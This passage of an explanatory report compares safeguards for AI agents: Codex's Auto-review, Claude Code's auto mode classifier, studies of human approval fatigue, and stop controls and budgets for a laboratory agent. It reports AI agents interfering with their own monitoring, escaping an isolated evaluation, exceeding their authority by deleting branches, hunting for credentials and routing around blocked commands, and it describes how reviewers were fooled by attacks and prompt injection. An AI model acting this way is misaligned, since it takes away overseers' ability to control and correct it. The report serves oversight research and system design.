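None of these tests shows how many harmful actions would get through in ordinary use, because that also depends on how many reach the reviewer. OpenAI also does not report how well people do on the same cases. Its account of how its users behave makes it plausible that the reviewer does better than a developer on their sixtieth request of the hour, but the April results do not establish this.

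### What the reviewer can miss

OpenAI says Auto-review gives no deterministic guarantee, so users can't rely on it to block a given kind of action every time, as they could with a firewall rule. During testing, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues are fixing the cases they found, but they do not expect this type of system ever to provide such guarantees. The sandbox or a fixed rule should therefore block anything an agent must never do, while the reviewer is better suited to actions whose acceptability depends on context.

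The reviewer also does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox. Codex can overwrite a day of work that the developer has not yet saved to Git, and this will not trigger a review. It can also write a faulty script that does damage a week later, when someone runs it on a live server with full rights. A model deliberately hiding its aims could cause harm in the same ways, or could disguise a harmful request as innocent. OpenAI says that Auto-review does not protect against such scheming, and recommends additional monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning.

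*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes further controls for the company's own staff. Its settings rule out full-access mode, and employees cannot override them. Codex can connect to expected sites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones and cannot reach some at all. There are also rules for particular commands, including one that lets Codex list and view proposed code changes on GitHub without approval but does not cover posting there. AISI had no such distinction between reading and posting when its test agents approached a real project on GitHub.

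OpenAI also keeps logs of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. When a security alert flags unusual activity on an employee's computer, another AI agent reads the relevant logs and passes its analysis to the security team. This review can cover actions that never reached the sandbox boundary, but only after they have happened, and mostly when an alert has prompted it.

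Isolation can fail as well. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR (2026), an independent evaluator, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

OpenAI has changed Auto-review since the spring. *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it was mandatory for internal Codex use by October 2026. That month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had interfered with the monitoring of agents' behavior during internal tasks, and that nothing had stopped either run automatically. OpenAI has not established why the agents interfered. Auto-review now detects and blocks attempts to disable this monitoring.

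The new check is useful, but it is another judgment by a model and has the weaknesses found in the April tests. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, objected that monitoring is unreliable when the monitored agent can switch it off. It is more reliable to put the monitor where the agent cannot reach it. OpenAI says it already does this for Codex by running the monitoring in the service that handles requests to the model. Other agents had started workloads that had no monitoring of their own. OpenAI is working toward a system that would automatically stop any workload without an approved monitoring plan, but has given no date for it.

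The April catch rates are also becoming outdated, because they come from a reviewer that ran on GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's agents have since moved to GPT-6 models. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risk and working out what the user wanted, so a newer reviewer should catch more. But the agents that write the requests have improved too, and a more capable agent may be better at making a bad request look reasonable.

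## Claude Code: permission prompts compared with an automated reviewer

Codex relies first on a sandbox and asks for approval only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. Anthropic's Claude Code originally relied on its user, who had to approve nearly every change it made. In August 2026 Anthropic made a reviewer model the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, arguing that many users were approving prompts by reflex. Its main evidence was an experiment in which 1,053 people each saw one dangerous command among routine approval requests, and about one in seven refused it.

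### A prompt before every command

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement of March 2026, describes the original default, in which every file write and shell command needed the user's approval. A developer who asked Claude to fix a failing test might have to approve an edit, a test run, the installation of a missing package and another test run. The developer could also write an allow-rule, which approves in advance any command that matches a pattern, or turn the prompts off with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Claude Code also had an optional sandbox, but each new capability needed configuring.

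Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report from March, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, gives a figure of 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of how carefully people read the prompts, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI's reviewer model, which doesn't get tired, approved 713 of 720 requests in the snapshot described earlier.

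Claude Code can also draft a plan and ask for approval before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. Part of the gap between this rate and the rate for permission prompts has nothing to do with safety, since the button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning", and people presumably press it when they just want something done differently. But plans also give users more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval prompts across products and finds that plans and previews of file changes contain the most information, while the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, contains the least.

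Many users had stopped answering the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic puts the share who allow any shell command at 5%. Another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as `python` or `node`, which is nearly as permissive. About 62% of users had either used the mode without prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, so the practical alternative to an automated reviewer in those sessions was no reviewer.

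*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files.

### The three tiers of auto mode

In auto mode, each action the agent requests passes through up to three tiers. The first tier approves tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, and applies the user's rules. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow-rule broad enough to run arbitrary code. Otherwise, for the 43% of users with interpreter rules, the most dangerous commands would skip the reviewer. Narrow rules, such as one that allows `npm test`, stay in force.

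The second tier approves edits to files inside the project because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else goes to the third tier, the reviewer model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. That includes shell commands, web requests, actions through connected services, changes to files outside the project, and launching further agents.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, yes or no. If it does not flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the same model reviews the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower and more expensive reasoning is rarely needed.

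The reviewer is instructed to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer is supposed to evaluate the script. It also reads the user's consent narrowly. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission. *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's product documentation, lists many actions that the reviewer blocks by default, including production deployments, database migrations, mass deletion of cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

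In auto mode, Claude Code would have sent the command that wiped Lemkin's database at Replit, `npm run db:push`, to the reviewer, because that mode suspends allow-rules for scripts of this kind. The reviewer blocks production migrations, and it also treats limits the user has stated in conversation, such as Lemkin's freeze, as reasons to block. But it would have needed information that the command touched live data, and even Lemkin had not realised that the app had no separate test database. A stated limit can also get lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary software enforces in every mode.

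### Why the reviewer does not see the agent's explanations

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the text the agent wrote between tool calls, because a capable agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something similar. It also removes the results of tool calls, since an attacker could plant instructions in web pages or files.

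Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. When it could also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions users had plainly asked for. OpenAI, by contrast, shows Codex's reviewer some of the agent's messages and some of the tool results.

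Hiding the results can keep the reviewer from catching mistakes. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent requests the cancellation of job abc123. The reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it, or whose job it is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured the effect with nine models under a common procedure. Even after the researchers had spelled out which jobs the agent could cancel, the reviewers approved 60% of the wrong cancellations without tool results, compared with 4% when the results were included. However, Anthropic hides the results because they may contain hostile text, and the researchers did not plant any in this test.

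The agent still has to read web pages and files, so a separate program first scans each tool result and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. To succeed, a prompt injection has to mislead the agent despite any warning and produce an action that looks legitimate to a reviewer that never saw the attacker's text.

As in Codex, a blocked agent must find a safer route rather than work around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session total. At the false-alarm rate Anthropic measured in March, a harmless session would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 actions.

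An unattended run has no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the later documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a series of false alarms from ending a long job, but it also removes the forced stop from sessions that nobody is watching.

### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic built auto mode mainly to guard against overeager actions and honest mistakes, because its own staff had run into both. In incidents from its internal log, one agent deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Another agent hit an authentication error and began searching settings files for other tokens. The agent at PocketOS appears to have done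 much the same a month after Anthropic published its report.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | False alarms on ordinary work | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

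The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. At 1,000 actions an hour, the first stage alone would block 85 harmless actions, while both stages would block four. Anthropic chose to use both because four false alarms are much easier to tolerate. An organisation that was more worried about one bad action than about 80 interruptions might use only the first stage, particularly since the agent usually only has to try again after a false alarm.

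The 17% is about nine actions out of 52. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The reviewer treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

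In August, Anthropic added three internal cases in which auto mode had worked. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, one agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic chose these examples, so they don't show how often auto mode fails.

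### One planted command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that they were taking part in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

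The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
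| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

For anyone who wants a person to back up the model, the most important column is the one for the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The testers caught six of them, or about 5%. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the example from the first section, where an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and two of them are harmful, auto mode alone would let one harmful action through every four and a half hours. If a typical tester also reviewed every action, one would get through every four hours and 50 minutes.

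A second check helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If that were true here, we would expect the testers to have caught about 16 of the 116. They did much better on the commands that auto mode also blocked, refusing 15% of them. Presumably, some commands were harder for both people and models to recognise as dangerous.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue in coding agents so far, although the decline may be partly an artefact. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of each command was randomized, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

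Still, fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Anthropic's testers missed five in six dangerous commands even early in the session, which is worse than the exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation. An employer who cut the number of prompts from 60 to ten might therefore raise the share of dangerous commands its staff catch only from 5% to 17%. The testers may have brought habits from years of clicking through dialog boxes, or they may not have understood the commands, and a break would not fix either problem.

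### How far the result carries

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a developer guarding the company's live database has a much stronger reason to read a prompt and knows the system better. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and real users' settings do not suggest great vigilance. The figure for developers at work may well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times higher to match auto mode.

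The study planted one command per tester, which is enough to estimate the average catch rate among people like these to within about two percentage points. But with only one command each, the study can't show whether everyone catches such commands occasionally or a seventh of people catch nearly all of them. The difference matters because in the second case a company could identify its careful reviewers and give them the most important approvals.

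The planted commands were also easier to catch than many real ones. Each replaced a prompt from the tester's session, so it probably had little to do with the task, which makes it easier for a reviewer model to spot than an overeager action. Auto mode caught 83% of the 52 real overeager actions, somewhat below its 89% in this experiment, although the two samples are too different for a close comparison. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused during the experiment, so the catch rates cannot be weighed against false alarms.

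Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. Auto mode lets its agents run for hours without interruption, and at business customers that have adopted it, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic commissioned the study and published the result in a product announcement. The announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was in those labeled "clearly dangerous".

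An independent study shows how much the human rate depends on the task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. One group of 34 approved or refused every action based on a plain-language description, and blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond instructions.

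Sixty percent is more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, though some of the difference comes from the study's design. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, compared with one in a whole session for Anthropic's testers, and nobody had to answer more than 18 prompts. Refusal rates also varied widely between actions. Nearly four in five people refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, but only about one in eight refused an unrequested call to the airport, which many may have welcomed. Still, the result suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. People do better when the prompt describes, in words they understand, what is about to happen and who it will affect.

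Sending people fewer requests did not help them. For a second group of 44, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that were out of bounds. These participants blocked an average of 54% of the seven. A third group wrote their own standing rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that their rules sent back to them.

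### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database.

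The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. Suppose six in every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in either mode. If the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, including all six harmful ones each time, the shares are 6% and 2.4% even though the rate of serious harm is the same. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged each kind of session. Users also chose their own mode, and people who picked auto mode in its first months may have done different work. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little to it.

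### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Auto mode does far worse when the user's request is vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left unclear which targets were permitted or how risky the task was, such as cleaning up old files without saying whose. Claude Code ran 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change.

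Some of these never reached the reviewer, because the second tier automatically approves edits to files inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the changes. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, the agent got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Even among the actions the reviewer did examine, it missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues stress that this does not contradict the 17% that Anthropic reported, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

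Yang and colleagues repeated the tasks in the autumn with a newer version of Claude Code. Its reviewer missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. The difference between blocking 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones could easily be chance. Codex's reviewer had the same weakness, missing 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions. When the researchers used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as Claude Code's reviewer, it refused to answer at the second stage, which the software treats as a block. Misses fell to one in 24, but the number of legitimate actions blocked in another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

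Telling the reviewer the limits did help. Across the three products that Yang and colleagues tested, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, for instance that the agent could delete only Alex's files for a particular component in the development area. On the same recorded actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's reviewer fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents ran the full tasks again with the added sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

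Yang and colleagues derived those sentences from the answer key, so a real user would struggle to match them. The researchers did not test partial or mistaken sentences. Even so, the size of the improvement suggests that much of what looks like poor judgment in a reviewer model is a lack of information that the user usually has.

### Tests by outside attackers

Anthropic hired two outside organisations to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across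 both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic had used attacks from the first set to make the improvements.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists several design problems that the exercise left open. One is whether a reviewer should step in when the agent writes a risky change or only when it runs or publishes it. Auto mode mostly waits until the agent runs or publishes the change, since edits inside the project go unchecked. This avoids many false alarms but gives the reviewer only a few chances to stop harm.

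Trajectory Labs, the other organisation, tested prompt injection. It wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would steal data, commit fraud or capture passwords, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

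The zero is weaker evidence of auto mode's effectiveness than it appears. With every safeguard in Claude Code switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the same generation of Claude models. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would keep adapting attacks to the current system until one succeeded.

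Software developer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepted that people approve prompts by reflex and that auto mode is the better option. He was less persuaded by the prompt injection results and asked for independent confirmation. Later in August, security researcher Johann Rehberger got an injection past auto mode (Willison, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026).

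### Should people still review production changes?

Anthropic's announcement ends by recommending that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its engineers had written in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of such systems. Auto mode has nevertheless continued to become the default for more users. According to the current edition of *Choose a permission mode*, new versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. The documentation suggests Manual mode, which prompts for most actions, for sensitive work. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that the configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still starts in Manual.

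The experiment offers very little support for this advice. It found that a typical person adds about half a percentage point to auto mode's catch rate, but Manual mode replaces the model with the person instead of using both. A user who switches to Manual for a delicate job loses the reviewer that did far better in the experiment and goes back to answering a stream of prompts.

A user can also stay in auto mode and write an "ask" rule that requires a person's approval for particular commands, such as those that touch the live database. This keeps the requests rare enough to stand out. But Claude Code applies the user's rules before it consults the reviewer model, so on those commands, too, the person's judgment appears to replace the model's. The documented way to get both judgments is to let the reviewer block the action, as it does by default with production deployments, and then approve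 a retry by hand. The person would at least know that the reviewer had blocked the action. Yan's second group, who saw mainly actions that a model had referred to them, still approved nearly half of those that went too far, although their prompts did not recommend an answer.

The tests with vague requests provide the best argument for human review. A developer who reads "delete these 14 files" may know that three of them belong to a colleague, while a reviewer model has this information only if someone has written it down. Careful people evidently catch some bad actions, since Anthropic built part of its set of 52 from cases where an employee had said no. When a mistake could destroy a company's records, even a small chance of catching it may justify a minute of someone's time.

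These are reasons to think that careful review could work, but none of these studies tested whether it does. Anthropic's advice depends on an attentive person who knows the system and looks at a few important changes, while the people in its experiment had no stake in the outcome and worked through a long series of routine prompts. A fair test would give engineers a short list of changes to their own production systems, describe each change's effect in plain language, and plant a few bad ones that auto mode had already let through.

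## A laboratory agent with a fixed budget and a stop control

Claude Code and Codex ask a person or a reviewer model to approve actions one at a time. A University of Toronto laboratory has tried an agent that asks a person once to approve a whole series of measurements. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes this agent, which chooses which samples to measure on a real instrument and can work for hours without further approval. The researcher gets fewer prompts, but much then depends on the limits set at the start and on the controls that stop the agent.

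### What the researcher approves

A self-driving laboratory combines automated instruments with software that chooses the next experiment. The instrument here separates the chemicals in a sample and helps identify them by their mass. Each measurement uses one injection, a tiny volume of liquid drawn from a well in a plastic plate.

Liu and colleagues call a series of measurements a campaign. Before a campaign can start, the agent drafts a plan, and an approval card appears in its chat with the researcher. The card lists the objective, the wells the agent may measure, the measurement method, the volume of each injection and the maximum number of injections. If the researcher clicks Deny, the plan stays a draft and nothing reaches the instrument. A separate switch enables the agent to act, and the researcher can turn it off at any time.

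After approval, the agent decides alone which well to measure next, interprets the results, repeats failed measurements and closes the campaign. It can never approve its own campaign, measure a well outside the plan, exceed the injection budget, take the instrument from another user, delete records or alter the log of its own tool calls.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises developers to tie any standing approval to a specific command, parameter or resource, because a blanket approval removes human oversight from a whole class of actions. The campaign card meets that standard much better than the rules of the Codex users who allowed every command beginning with `python`. Standing approval is also easier to justify when the actions are alike. A coding agent's next 20 commands may have almost nothing in common, but 20 injections by the same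 method differ mainly in which well they come from, so a researcher who had approved the first would learn little from 19 more prompts.

Several programs check each submission. Software on the laboratory server, where the agent also runs, checks the switch, the emergency stop, the approved limits and the method. A second service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the researcher's project. A third, on the instrument's own computer, checks that the instrument is free, that its queue of at most 20 runs has room, and that the method is on an approved list. The instrument's computer does not check the injection budget, so the budget is less well protected than the method. The budget falls short of the strongest position in Besanson's ranking, which is a barrier wholly outside the agent's process.

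### One campaign from proposal to close

The agent proposed an experiment to find which type and amount of oxidant produced the most of an organic dye. Chemists reviewed the design, which had six oxidant systems at four strengths each plus four controls, for 28 wells in all. People handled all the chemicals. They mixed the reactions by hand, left them for 16 hours, stopped them chemically and loaded the plate.

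The agent first submitted 11 single injections outside any campaign, which it could do only when the researcher had turned the switch on. When it tried to submit one before then, the software blocked the attempt, and the agent posted its request in the chat instead. The budget capped only the campaign, not the agent's total use of the instrument, so these 11 injections did not count toward it, although they were more than a third of the 31 the agent submitted.

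The researcher then approved a campaign of up to 20 injections. About 20 minutes later, the researcher decided that the agent should measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign's record, outside the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, and nothing went wrong. Still, a limit offers little protection if the software doesn't secure the place where it is stored, and a system with no proper way to change a plan encourages people to bypass approval. Baum and colleagues want people to supervise more before the agent starts, but in this case a person who knew the experiment well changed the plan within half an hour.

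From then on, the work ran in a loop. The agent submitted a well, and the instrument measured it. A background program detected the finished measurement, copied the file and woke the agent, which interpreted the result, recorded it and chose the next well. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

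The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. Potassium permanganate at the highest strength clearly performed best, and a separate analysis with the manufacturer's software gave the same result. Three chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye and found it consistent with the evidence. The agent recognised that two wells had probably failed because the sample had not transferred properly. After the last injection, the researcher asked it to try both again. It resubmitted one, but the instrument's computer rejected the job because somebody was operating the instrument directly. The log shows no retry of the other well.

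### Twelve refusals and 23 simulated campaigns

During the physical campaign, the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Six were repeats, of which three were identical calls and three were requests for wells already in the queue. Two tried to create a campaign that already existed, two came while another session was using the instrument, and one came when the queue was full. The remaining call was a request made before the researcher had turned on the switch, and it was the only one that tested whether the software would enforce a person's decision. The refusals are good evidence that the checks work during ordinary operation and that the agent adjusts when they block it.

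They are much weaker evidence about the limits on the approval card. The agent never asked for an unapproved method, and it stopped ten injections short of the raised budget, so neither check had to block a request. Liu and colleagues report no attempt to make the agent break its limits, for instance with a prompt injection. They also point out that the checks control which requests reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is chemically dangerous. Chemists had reviewed the design in this case, but an agent that ordered its own reactions would need a separate hazard check.

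Because the researcher had asked for every well, the physical campaign could not show whether the agent makes good choices under a tight budget. Liu and colleagues tested this afterward by replacing the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored result for whichever well the agent picked. They ran 23 campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. The agent never identified the best well with one or two injections, found it in two of three campaigns with four, and always found it with eight or more. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 injections on average.

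Random choice is easy to beat, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and they did not compare the agent with standard methods for choosing experiments. All 23 campaigns used the same plate and the same model, Claude Opus 5. The simulations give some reason to trust the agent's choice of samples on a plate like this one, but they provide no information about physical faults or about stopping the equipment.

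### Stopping the agent and stopping the equipment

The researcher can halt the agent in two ways. The Stop control cancels the agent's current turn, after which the researcher can abandon the campaign. The emergency stop revokes the agent's permission to act, refuses new submissions and prevents the background program from waking the agent until someone releases the stop. Neither control interrupts an injection already under way, and Liu and colleagues did not use either one during the physical campaign.

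The injection continues because the instrument's own software has controlled the pumps and valves since the agent submitted the request. Cancelling the agent's turn sends nothing to that software. Letting the injection finish also seems better here. The seven-minute method ends by flushing the instrument with strong solvent and restoring the starting mixture, so stopping halfway could leave residue that spoils the next measurement.

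A designer also has to decide what happens to queued runs when somebody stops the agent. Liu and colleagues assumed in their simulations that each run takes 15 minutes, so a full queue of 20 would keep an instrument busy for five hours after the stop.

With other equipment, stopping the agent without making the equipment safe could injure someone. Suppose an agent turns on a reactor's heater, intending to turn it off ten minutes later, and a researcher presses Stop after five. The heater stays on, and the only program that would have turned it off is no longer running. Cutting all power may be worse, because a reaction that gives off heat needs continued cooling. The safe state depends on the equipment and what it is doing at the time. Someone who knows the equipment has to define that state in advance, and something other than the agent has to put the equipment into it, which is why process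 plants have independent shutdown systems.

*PUDA* (2026) describes a design for connecting agents to laboratory hardware. It places much of this responsibility in the drivers, the programs that operate each device. An agent can choose a named command and fill in its settings, but it cannot rewrite the code that moves the hardware, and it can reset a device only if people have reviewed a reset command for it. A reviewed "make safe" command could work the same way, and the agent, a timer or a person at the bench could trigger it.

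*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a filter that adjusts dangerous commands before they reach the equipment. The filter tracks a safety margin, such as the gap between a reactor's temperature and its limit, and restricts how fast that margin can shrink. In the simplest version,

rate of heating ≤ γ × (temperature limit − current temperature)

where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. With a limit of 80 °C and γ at 0.1 per minute, a reactor at 70 °C may warm by at most 1 °C a minute, and one at 79 °C by at most 0.1 °C. If the agent's command satisfies the rule, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that does. This works only if the sensors are accurate and the cooling is strong enough. If a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, no permitted command satisfies the rule.

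*Safe-SDL* also treats each physical operation like a database transaction. The software reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, tests it against the safety limits, carries it out and confirms the result. If any stage fails, the software aborts the operation and rolls it back, as a database discards a half-finished change. But once the equipment has moved, a rollback can't undo steps such as mixing two reagents, so the simulation and the test before the operation have to provide most of the protection.

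*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) describes a later design that uses *Safe-SDL* to check actions before they reach the hardware and keeps monitoring during long waits. If a step takes too long, the measurements deteriorate, or the safety margin becomes too small, the software is supposed to block further actions and start a prewritten safe-abort procedure. This is the right kind of solution to the heater problem, but its developers have yet to test it systematically on hardware.

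Software also cannot reliably verify what is physically in front of a robot. In *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent directed a chemistry robot through a five-day campaign of 23 experiments. The robot's own service keeps the record of its state, accepts one campaign at a time and rejects requests that do not fit that state. Before any chemistry starts, a technician must also log in locally and certify that the vials are where the software expects them, since an approval card on a screen would not reveal that two vials had been swapped.

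### Caps on steps, money and time

The injection budget is a run limit on a physical resource. Software for building agents more often caps steps or spending. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same loop as Claude Code, has no default limit on turns or spending, though *How the agent loop works* recommends a budget for agents in live use. Google's *Runtime Configuration*, for a similar kit, gives a default of 500 model calls per run. Developers can remove that cap, but Google advises against doing so in production. Google's default is safer because it protects developers who never think about setting a limit. But 500 calls is very loose for a task like the pharmacist's dose correction, which should take fewer than eight. A sensible cap is the number of steps the task normally needs plus a margin.

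A cap on turns also does not limit the number of actions. In OpenAI's *Runner*, a turn is one call to the model, including any tool calls that result, so a single turn can change several records. Liu and colleagues instead counted injections, the quantity the researcher wanted to limit.

Spending can exceed a cap set in the Agent SDK because the SDK receives the cost of a response only after the response arrives. The excess can be as much as the cost of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. A small overspend rarely matters, but one extra unit of a scarce sample or a drug could cause harm. Limits on these need to be checked before each use, as the Toronto software checks the injection budget before each submission.

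If a tool call passes its time limit, the kit described in OpenAI's *Running agents* can report an error, but the error does not show whether the action happened. The instrument may still be working on it. An agent that tries again may then measure the sample twice or enter a patient's order twice. The Toronto software guards against this by refusing repeated calls and wells that are already in the queue.

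The counter should be kept where the agent cannot reset it, and it should last as long as the job. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a counter in a gateway, a separate program that passes the agent's calls to the model. Once the count reaches the cap, the gateway refuses further calls. The gateway is a good place for the counter, but by default the counters expire after an hour, which is too soon for a campaign that runs unattended for more than eight hours. In Anthropic's kit, a message still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit starts a new turn count, but the spending total carries over. The Toronto system stores the count in the campaign's record, so restarting the software does not reset it.

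The size of a cap can also change how an agent works. In the one simulated campaign where the Toronto agent had enough injections for all 28 wells, it went through the plate in order and did not reach the best well until its 21st injection. With tighter budgets, it started with the wells it expected to be most informative. A single run is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a generous limit is harmless.

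### Work left unfinished at the cap

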